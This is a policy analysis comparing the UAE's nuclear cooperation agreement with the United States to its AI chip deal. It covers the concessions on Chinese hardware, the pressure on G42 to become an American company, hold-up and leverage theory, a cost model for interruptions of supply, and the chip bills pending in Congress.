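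The UAE has therefore kept its ability to train models, although money, chips and people limit what it can do. Just Security noted in July that most new Gulf AI deals applied existing technology, such as the banking tools G42 is developing with Santander, and that G42 has less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies. Those limits are commercial and could change without an amendment to the agreement with Washington.

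### Chinese hardware since 2025

Of the AI capabilities the UAE might have given up, it conceded most on Chinese hardware. G42 had already removed its Huawei equipment before the deal, and Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China. In May 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba told an audience in Washington that the UAE had "made a choice", was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging (*Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026).

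The UAE's choice is weaker than a renunciation because its government can reverse it. The published framework does not forbid Emirati organisations from buying Chinese AI chips, and the UAE has passed no law like its 2009 ban on enrichment. The break with China has also been selective. An analyst quoted by KSL when the UAE and the United States signed the deal said it "doesn't mean abandoning China". Huawei's AI cloud service reached the UAE only weeks before Al Otaiba's speech, so the government evidently did not regard its choice as binding on every company in the country.

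American law discourages the use of Chinese chips whether or not the UAE agrees. On 13 May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export controls. The UAE therefore made no special concession by heeding that warning.

Huawei probably could not have supplied the campus. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. That total was less than half of the 500,000 American chips a year reported for the UAE, and Huawei's chips were weaker. Kessler's estimate may have been low, since he had an interest in making American controls look effective. But even if Huawei could have made several times as many chips, it would have struggled to supply both China and Abu Dhabi.

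G42 has looked only at American alternatives to Nvidia. In September 2025 it was considering AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Buying from several American companies protects G42 if one raises prices or runs short, but the US government controls exports by all of them.

Even a minority stake in an American supplier became a liability. G42 bought 1 per cent of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021 and became its biggest customer. Semafor (2025) reported that by December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, after G42's involvement had delayed the company's plans to go public. G42 could still buy chips from Cerebras.

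The UAE made a real concession on China by limiting its choice of foreign suppliers. Giving up Huawei servers did not deprive it of a national chip industry, because buying them would not have created one. The concession resembles an exclusive-dealing arrangement, in which a company promises to buy from only one seller. The nuclear agreement does not restrict the UAE's choice of supplier in this way, and ENEC bought enrichment from Russia for years while the ban on Emirati enrichment was in force.

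### Control of the computing on Emirati soil

The UAE has accepted limits on who may use and run the chips in its territory. Its government cannot simply take over part of an American-run cluster in Abu Dhabi for its own projects.

The UAE did not have this computing capacity before. It supplied land, power and money for machines that American companies would otherwise have installed elsewhere, and accepted less than full control over them. Hosting these machines did not take away the UAE's ability to develop or run its own AI. The UAE may have given up the chance to build a campus of this size for its own use, but it could not have filled one without American chips.

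G42 has more control over its own clusters, though it is supervised. Approved Emirati organisations must accept regular audits, checks by outside firms and oversight by both governments, according to Al Otaiba's 2025 statement on the partnership. These rules limit which customers G42 can serve and set how it must protect its chips. As far as the published terms show, G42 can still decide what to compute for permitted users.

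The two governments discussed this balance at the first meeting of their working group in March 2026. Emirati officials wanted closer alignment with American technology and standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making", according to the joint account published by UAE Preferred, a website on business between the two countries. The Americans called their commitments, including continued access to chips, "ironclad", but made that access conditional on "demonstrable security compliance", which the United States would judge.

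The July rule then allowed Emirati government agencies to import advanced chips without a licence. The defence ministry could now build its own cluster and run its own models there, subject to BIS's general bans on certain uses. This makes it hard to argue that the UAE gave up national computing power in return for a share of somebody else's.

### Whether G42 must become an American company

G42's ownership is the only issue on which the United States has asked the UAE for something close to surrendering a national capability. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, or apply again to keep their approved status.

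The rule does not define what counts as a US company. Other parts of the American export regulations count any company organised under US law as a US person, whoever owns it, so registering a new parent company in Delaware might be enough. The rule describes Microsoft, Google and the other approved American entities as "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that G42 would have to move its head office. A third reading would require Americans to own most of the shares.

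The Emirati side may have already accepted the third reading. Just Security wrote that officials had reportedly promised G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". If that is right, a company registered in Delaware but still controlled from Abu Dhabi could comply with the wording of the rule but break the promise behind it. BIS would have to decide whether the wording or the promise mattered more, and its officials have left themselves wide discretion to do so.

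Reports of a possible sale of G42 shares became more definite over the summer. On 15 July, Al Bayan's *Wall Street Journal: G42 Discusses Selling Shares to American Investors* (2026) relayed a report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares. In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Two days later, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* (2026), Bloomberg reported that G42 was also considering selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect its access to chips.

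The second report, published on 4 September, relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to a summary by the technology site TNW, *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42's options included taking on an American majority shareholder or setting up a new entity in the United States, and it had not made a final decision. A G42 representative declined to comment on confidential discussions. By 5 December, with four months left, no buyer, price or new corporate structure had become public.

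G42 is still making plans as an Emirati company with business abroad. On 22 October it and five of its portfolio companies signed preliminary agreements with Greek partners, including a proposal for Core42 to supply computing at a new AI facility, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Explores Proposed Greek AI Factory as Terms Remain Open*. Ownership matters to such plans because a new majority owner could decide whether Core42 uses its chips and money in Greece, Abu Dhabi or Texas.

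G42's shareholders already include Mubadala and two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. TNW concluded from this that American investment and influence had not been enough for Washington, which now wants ownership. That is reasonable, though G42 may also have ordinary reasons to sell. Vijay Valecha, the chief investment officer of a Dubai brokerage, told AGBI that outside capital would let Gulf states expand their AI businesses without putting in proportionately more of their own money.

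American ownership would make G42 easier for the United States to supervise, because courts and regulators can demand documents from an American parent company much more easily than from one chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. That might answer some of the critics described in *Trump Unblocks Chips for the Emirates, Despite the Chinese Risk* (Mattone, 2026), who fear that G42's computing power could end up rented to China. But an American investor would also want revenue, and would not necessarily be stricter about customers than an Emirati one unless the law required it.

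How much the UAE would give up would depend on the terms of the sale. A majority shareholder normally chooses the board and decides what the company builds, whom it serves and which models it trains. Sheikh Tahnoon could keep some of that power through special voting rights or a veto, if Washington allowed it. A fifth of the chips was reportedly reserved for G42 as the Emirati share, so if Americans bought control of G42, American companies would control nearly all of the campus.

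Even then, the data centres and most of the staff would remain in the UAE. The sellers would also be paid for their stake in G42, which has a market price, whereas the UAE renounced enrichment without compensation for the plant it would never build. TII and MBZUAI could continue to develop models, but their access to new chips is less certain. The July rule covers government agencies but not contractors or organisations that depend on government grants, and BIS has not said whether it covers state research institutes or universities.

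G42 can refuse to sell. It would then lose its automatic permission in April and have to ask BIS to restore it, but neither the company nor the government would have broken an agreement. Under Article 7, by contrast, the UAE cannot choose to enrich uranium and face only slower paperwork. Pressure to sell can still be very effective, particularly on a company whose business depends on imported chips. If the sale goes ahead on the terms Bloomberg described, it will be the first time the AI deal has led the UAE to give up control of a capability it already had.

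### The Emirati case that access builds capability

Emirati officials do not describe the deal as a sacrifice. After the November 2025 chip approval, the UAE Embassy said Emirati investments in data centres, energy and chip manufacturing were part of a strategy to "strengthen capacity and resilience in both countries". At a private dinner in Washington in June 2026, speakers from Core42 and the investment fund MGX said the UAE had decided to "bet big on the U.S. AI stack" and hoped to export computing services as it had exported oil. They cited Barakah as an earlier example of infrastructure built in good time, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026).

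Barakah partly supports their case. Buying reactors gave the UAE's engineers operating skills they could not have gained otherwise, but Article 7 bars the country from applying those skills to enrichment. The AI deal has no similar limit. People who learn to run a large cluster for Microsoft or OpenAI could later run one for the Emirati government, and a team that trains a small model on imported chips can train a bigger one when more chips arrive.

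However, the capability will take time to build because much of the UAE's expertise comes from abroad. Just Security cited an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States. MBZUAI is meant to raise that figure. Until it does, the UAE depends on foreign specialists, who have had a reason to leave since February 2026 because of the war.

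## Who can withdraw, and at what cost

A commitment problem arises when a buyer gives up its alternative and the seller can then change the terms. The seller may raise the price, add conditions or deliver late, and the buyer must accept this as long as the new terms are still better than starting again elsewhere. A buyer that foresees the problem will ask for a firm contract or for leverage over the seller.

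The UAE twice took the risk of making a concession before it received access in return. It renounced enrichment before it had any reactors, and G42 scrapped its Huawei equipment well before the United States approved 35,000 advanced chips for the company.

### Which side gains the upper hand

Economists call the commercial version of this problem "hold-up", and Oliver Williamson did much of the early work on it. Suppose a power company builds a plant beside a coal mine. Before building, it can choose among many mines. Afterwards, the mine's owner can raise the price to just below the cost of buying coal elsewhere and hauling it in. The party whose investment is worth least outside the relationship loses leverage, whether it is buying or selling. Long contracts and joint ownership are common remedies.

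The American economist Raymond Vernon expected host countries to gain leverage over foreign companies. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises the theory he set out in 1971. A multinational company gets good terms at first, while it can still choose where to invest. Once it has built a mine or a factory, it cannot move the asset, so the government demands more. On this view, the UAE's position should improve with every American server that arrives in Abu Dhabi.

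Vernon's argument works best for natural resources. A government that takes over a copper mine can keep selling copper for decades, but one that seized a data centre would have chips that soon became outdated, and it would get no newer ones. Barakah is more like a mine, but the UAE paid for most of it, so the Korean loan gives the UAE fairly little leverage.

Farrell and Newman (2019) expect the state that controls the hub of a network to gain leverage, a result they call "weaponized interdependence". *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage. The controlling state can cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") or use the hub to gather information (the "panopticon effect"), in Farrell and Newman's terms. The state also needs domestic institutions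 that can give orders to the companies at the hub. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut others off. On the internet, the United States could gather information but lacked the institutions to demand that other countries lose access.

Farrell and Newman argued against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to have several hubs and one-sided dependence to diminish over time. Keohane and Nye's account fits the UAE's trade in nuclear fuel, since Barakah has several enrichment suppliers, none of them American. But American firms design all the AI chips the campus is known to be getting, and BIS has the legal power to stop sales, so Farrell and Newman's account fits the chip trade.

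The panopticon effect is also growing. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to run software that verifies the location and identity of their chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips. The requirement seems to be aimed at companies like Core42.

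Washington could in theory still put indirect pressure on Urenco and Orano over the fuel they supply to Barakah, though that would take a far worse quarrel with the UAE than any so far. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, many of its sanctions applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in America, because they depended on a financial network centred there. France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but most large European companies left Iran anyway.

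### What it takes to change the terms

Either country may terminate the 2009 nuclear agreement on 90 days' notice, but only after the other has committed one of the violations in Article 13. A US president could ignore this condition, but the United States would then itself be in breach.

The UAE would still be barred from enriching uranium after the agreement was terminated, even if the United States had broken it first, for as long as American items covered by the agreement remained in the country. Under Article 17 of the U.S. Government text, these items include components such as coolant pumps, provided the Emirati authorities confirmed on delivery that the agreement covered them. If they did, American pumps alone could keep the ban in force for the life of the plant, which would last into the 2080s if the reactors run for 60 years.

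The United States also accepted some limits on using its leverage. In the Agreed Minute it promised not to seek "any commercial or economic advantage from withholding consent" to activities such as moving or reprocessing spent fuel. It can cancel its advance approval for shipments to France only if the UAE fails to meet the conditions or if exceptional proliferation or security concerns require it. The United States decides whether such concerns exist, but it must at least assert that they do to cancel on that ground.

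No published promise of this kind covers chips. The Commerce Department reportedly held up approvals in 2025 to make the UAE deliver on its investment pledges. Such a promise would have prohibited that.

BIS can also change the chip rules quickly. The 2018 export control law exempts it from the usual requirements to give notice of a new rule, take public comments and wait before enforcing it. The July 2026 rule took effect on the day the Federal Register first made it available for public inspection. BIS could reverse it in the same way, and the UAE would have no claim under any text that either government has published.

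| | Nuclear agreement | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding agreement between governments | A four-paragraph framework and a BIS rule |
| Role of Congress | 90-day review before entry into force | No review |
| Duration | 30 years, and longer for the enrichment ban | Open-ended, except that G42's approval expires in April 2027 |
| How the United States can change the terms | With the UAE's agreement | By issuing a new rule |

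In November 2026 BIS showed other countries that the terms of access to chips can change after a company has invested. It began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. The requirement was part of new rules meant to stop barred users from reaching chips remotely. International Computer Concepts, an American server company, had set up its Asian hub in Malaysia before the change. Its vice president of sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

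The two deals differ in legal form, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The nuclear agreement does not oblige the United States to approve any particular export, so a hostile administration could delay fuel licences for months without terminating the agreement. The agreement mainly secures the UAE's renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing. The AI deal leaves both sides freer. The UAE could stop investing in American data centres or buy Chinese servers without violating any published obligation, though it would probably lose access to future American chips.

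### After supplies stop

If each of Barakah's four reactors refuels every 18 months and the refuellings are evenly spaced, one reactor needs fuel every four and a half months. If all deliveries stopped just after a refuelling and the plant had no spare fuel, the reactors would run out one by one at that interval, and two would still be running after ten months.

Each reactor uses about 39 tonnes of fuel in 18 months, so a stock of 156 tonnes of finished fuel would keep all four running for another year and a half. The uranium for that stock would cost about $400 million at the prices in ENEC's 2012 contracts, not counting the cost of making the fuel assemblies. Losing Korean specialists might hurt the plant sooner than losing fuel supplies.

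Unlike reactors, installed chips do not need refuelling, so if the United States banned all further sales, G42's machines would keep working as well as before but would fall behind newer ones. Nvidia's GB300 came out about five years after the A100 and is roughly 8 to 12 times as fast, so speed doubled every 17 to 20 months. If that pace continued, after a year and a half a cluster that received no new chips would be about half as fast as a new one with the same number of chips, and after three years it would be about a quarter as fast.

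Some chips would also break. If 5 per cent failed each year and G42 could not replace them, 86 per cent would still work after three years. The lack of software updates might be a bigger problem, since security flaws would go unfixed and new models might run poorly on old software. G42's engineers could fix some of these problems themselves, particularly with open-source software.

The American-run part of the campus could stop within hours if the operators closed its customers' accounts. Even with working chips in Abu Dhabi, Emirati users could also lose access to American AI services, as Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June 2026.

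The UAE could respond by seizing the machines, which are on its territory. To use them, it would need passwords, encryption keys and people who knew how to run the system. A seizure would also end any chance of getting newer chips and frighten off other foreign investors. The threat is therefore not very credible unless the UAE breaks completely with the United States.

### When a national capability would pay for itself

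A government deciding whether to build its own supply can compare the cost with the losses it would avoid. Let C be the extra yearly cost of a national capability over buying abroad. Let p be the probability of an interruption in a given year, L the loss if nothing replaced the missing supply, and s the share of that loss that stocks or other suppliers would prevent. The capability pays for itself if

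C < p × L × (1 − s)

The figures that follow are illustrative, although some of them start from the Emirati record.

For fuel, assume that enriching uranium in the UAE would cost $200 more per separative work unit than buying the service abroad. The reactors need about 720,000 units a year, so C, the extra annual cost, is $144 million. Barakah produces 40 million megawatt-hours a year. If each missing megawatt-hour costs the country $250, which is between the price of expensive gas power and the cost of a blackout, then L, the loss from a year without Barakah's output, is $10 billion. Assume also that fuel stocks and other enrichers would prevent 90 per cent of that loss, and that the chance of an interruption is 2 per cent a year.

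For chips, the equivalent capability would be a national industry making advanced processors. Its assumed cost is $10 billion a year, which is probably too low. Five clusters at the price of Stargate UAE would cost $150 billion, and a year without new chips or American operators might cost the UAE a tenth of that, $15 billion. If a fifth of the chips belong to G42 and keep working, s is 20 per cent. The assumed chance of an interruption is 10 per cent, because BIS can change a rule more easily than a president can break an agreement.

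| | Fuel | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly cost of own capability | $144 million | $10 billion |
| Loss from a one-year interruption, with no cover | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Share covered by stocks or other suppliers | 90% | 20% |
| Yearly probability of interruption | 2% | 10% |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $1.2 billion |

Buying abroad is cheaper in both cases, but for different reasons. For fuel, the result depends on stockpiles and other suppliers. Without them, the expected loss would be $200 million a year and the enrichment plant would pay for itself. The plant no longer pays for itself if they cover more than 28 per cent of that loss, which several competing enrichers and a modest stockpile could easily do.

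Without cover for chips, the UAE's expected loss would be only $1.5 billion a year, far below the $10 billion cost of a national chip industry. It cannot insure itself at a reasonable price, so it has to accept a much larger risk for chips than for fuel. Cheaper precautions could still be worthwhile, such as training engineers to run open models on several kinds of hardware.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats the probability of an interruption as fixed. Building an enrichment plant would violate Article 7 and give the United States the right to stop cooperating, so a plant meant to protect the UAE against an interruption would make one more likely. The formula also leaves out the value of enrichment as a route to a weapon, which matters more to some governments than the price of fuel.

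It also counts only actual interruptions, and a seller in a strong position may win concessions just by threatening one. A buyer that gives way each time will have a perfect supply record. The pressure on G42 to become an American company is closer to hold-up than anything in Barakah's history. The United States has not cut G42 off, but it has set a date when G42's automatic access will end.

### What the UAE can withhold

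The UAE also has leverage, and BIS listed much of it when explaining the July rule. BIS valued Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion and called the UAE America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. The investment figure probably includes sovereign funds' shareholdings as well as factories and offices, and BIS had reason to make the relationship sound valuable.

The UAE's investments give it leverage mainly before the money is spent. An Emirati-owned data centre in Texas cannot move and is subject to American courts and regulators, so Vernon's argument favours the United States here. The matching investments still give both countries something to lose, since American companies will have expensive equipment in Abu Dhabi and Emirati funds own part of the American industry. Williamson compared such arrangements to an exchange of hostages, which can make each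 side's promises more believable.

The Gulf's energy and land were a stronger attraction before the war with Iran. The region still has gas, sunshine and space, but a data centre there now needs air defences, and investors willing to wait can find power elsewhere. The UAE's location, which makes it useful to the American military, is also why Iran attacks it.

Military cooperation has produced the clearest result. BIS cited the UAE's help in the war when it loosened the rules, and wrote that better access to military goods would equip Emirati forces to support American interests in the region. The UAE keeps this leverage because Washington will need help again, and the UAE can decide each time how much to give. But it cannot easily threaten to send the troops home, because it also needs American protection from Iran.

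The Chinese alternative is weaker than it was before G42 broke with Huawei. The UAE can still use it in negotiations, since American officials worry about even a partial return to Chinese technology. But the threat is convincing only if the UAE would accept losing Nvidia's newest chips.

Saudi Arabia provides a rough test of how much these advantages matter. It also has money, energy and land, and in November 2025 its company received approval for the same number of chips as the UAE's G42, even though the UAE by then had a published framework, had broken with Huawei and had promised matching investments. The UAE moved ahead only in July 2026, after the war had given it something new to offer. Senate Democrats give another explanation, alleging that favourable decisions followed Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege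 UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026).

Washington seems to respond more to what a partner can still provide or refuse than to what that partner has already done. Two decisions cannot prove this, but the nuclear record also supports it. Saudi Arabia kept its option to enrich uranium and got easier terms on enrichment than the UAE, which had already given up its own.

### Chip bills and the new Congress

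On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed for the first time three bills that would tighten controls on chip technology, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, although leaders had not released the final text by 4 December.

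All three are aimed mainly at China, but they would also affect the UAE. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government had denounced the plan in July.

| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, target remote use by Chinese firms, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced-chip sales | Stricter customer checks, and perhaps votes on some Emirati licences |
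| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad | A legal duty similar to G42's voluntary tracking plan |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron | A weaker Chinese alternative |

The GB300s approved for G42 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would make the ones in Abu Dhabi more attractive to smugglers and to Chinese companies looking to rent computing power. Faisal reports that Nvidia has also stopped selling its older H200 chips to China under licence, which removes one legal way to meet that demand. The UAE can expect closer inspection even though the ban does not target it.

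The 30-day window may matter less than it appears, because it applies to licences, which the UAE's approved entities no longer need for advanced chips. But if G42 loses its approved status in April 2027, its orders will need licences again. Congress might then be able to block those orders, depending on whether the final text extends the window to countries such as the UAE.

The Chip Security Act could help the UAE. A public law on tracking would be harder to change than a secret licence condition, and it would also apply to Saudi Arabia and every other buyer. G42 has already announced a system that may satisfy it.

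Democrats take control of Congress in January, and they have called for more oversight of chip exports, according to MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls*. Senator Warren, who would normally become chair of the Banking Committee, supports all three bills and wants every exported chip "tagged". She has been the leading critic of the UAE's access. Trump would probably veto a law that put the UAE back under full licensing, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. They might do better to put such a measure in next year's defence bill, since Congress overrode Trump's 2020 veto of a defence bill.

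The UAE can also count less on Nvidia, which is now unlikely to lobby hard for G42. In 2025 the company lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill. Now it says it trusts Congress to set appropriate limits, and it has asked for a law to back the new rules on remote access. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. On 3 December senators questioned him about export controls at a televised hearing, where he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

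The new majority may have the most influence over decisions that BIS has yet to make. BIS must decide by 6 April, three months after the new Congress meets, whether to extend G42's approval, and officials will know they may have to defend the decision under oath. The next president, who takes office in January 2029, could remove G42 or the UAE as a whole from the favourable list without asking Congress.
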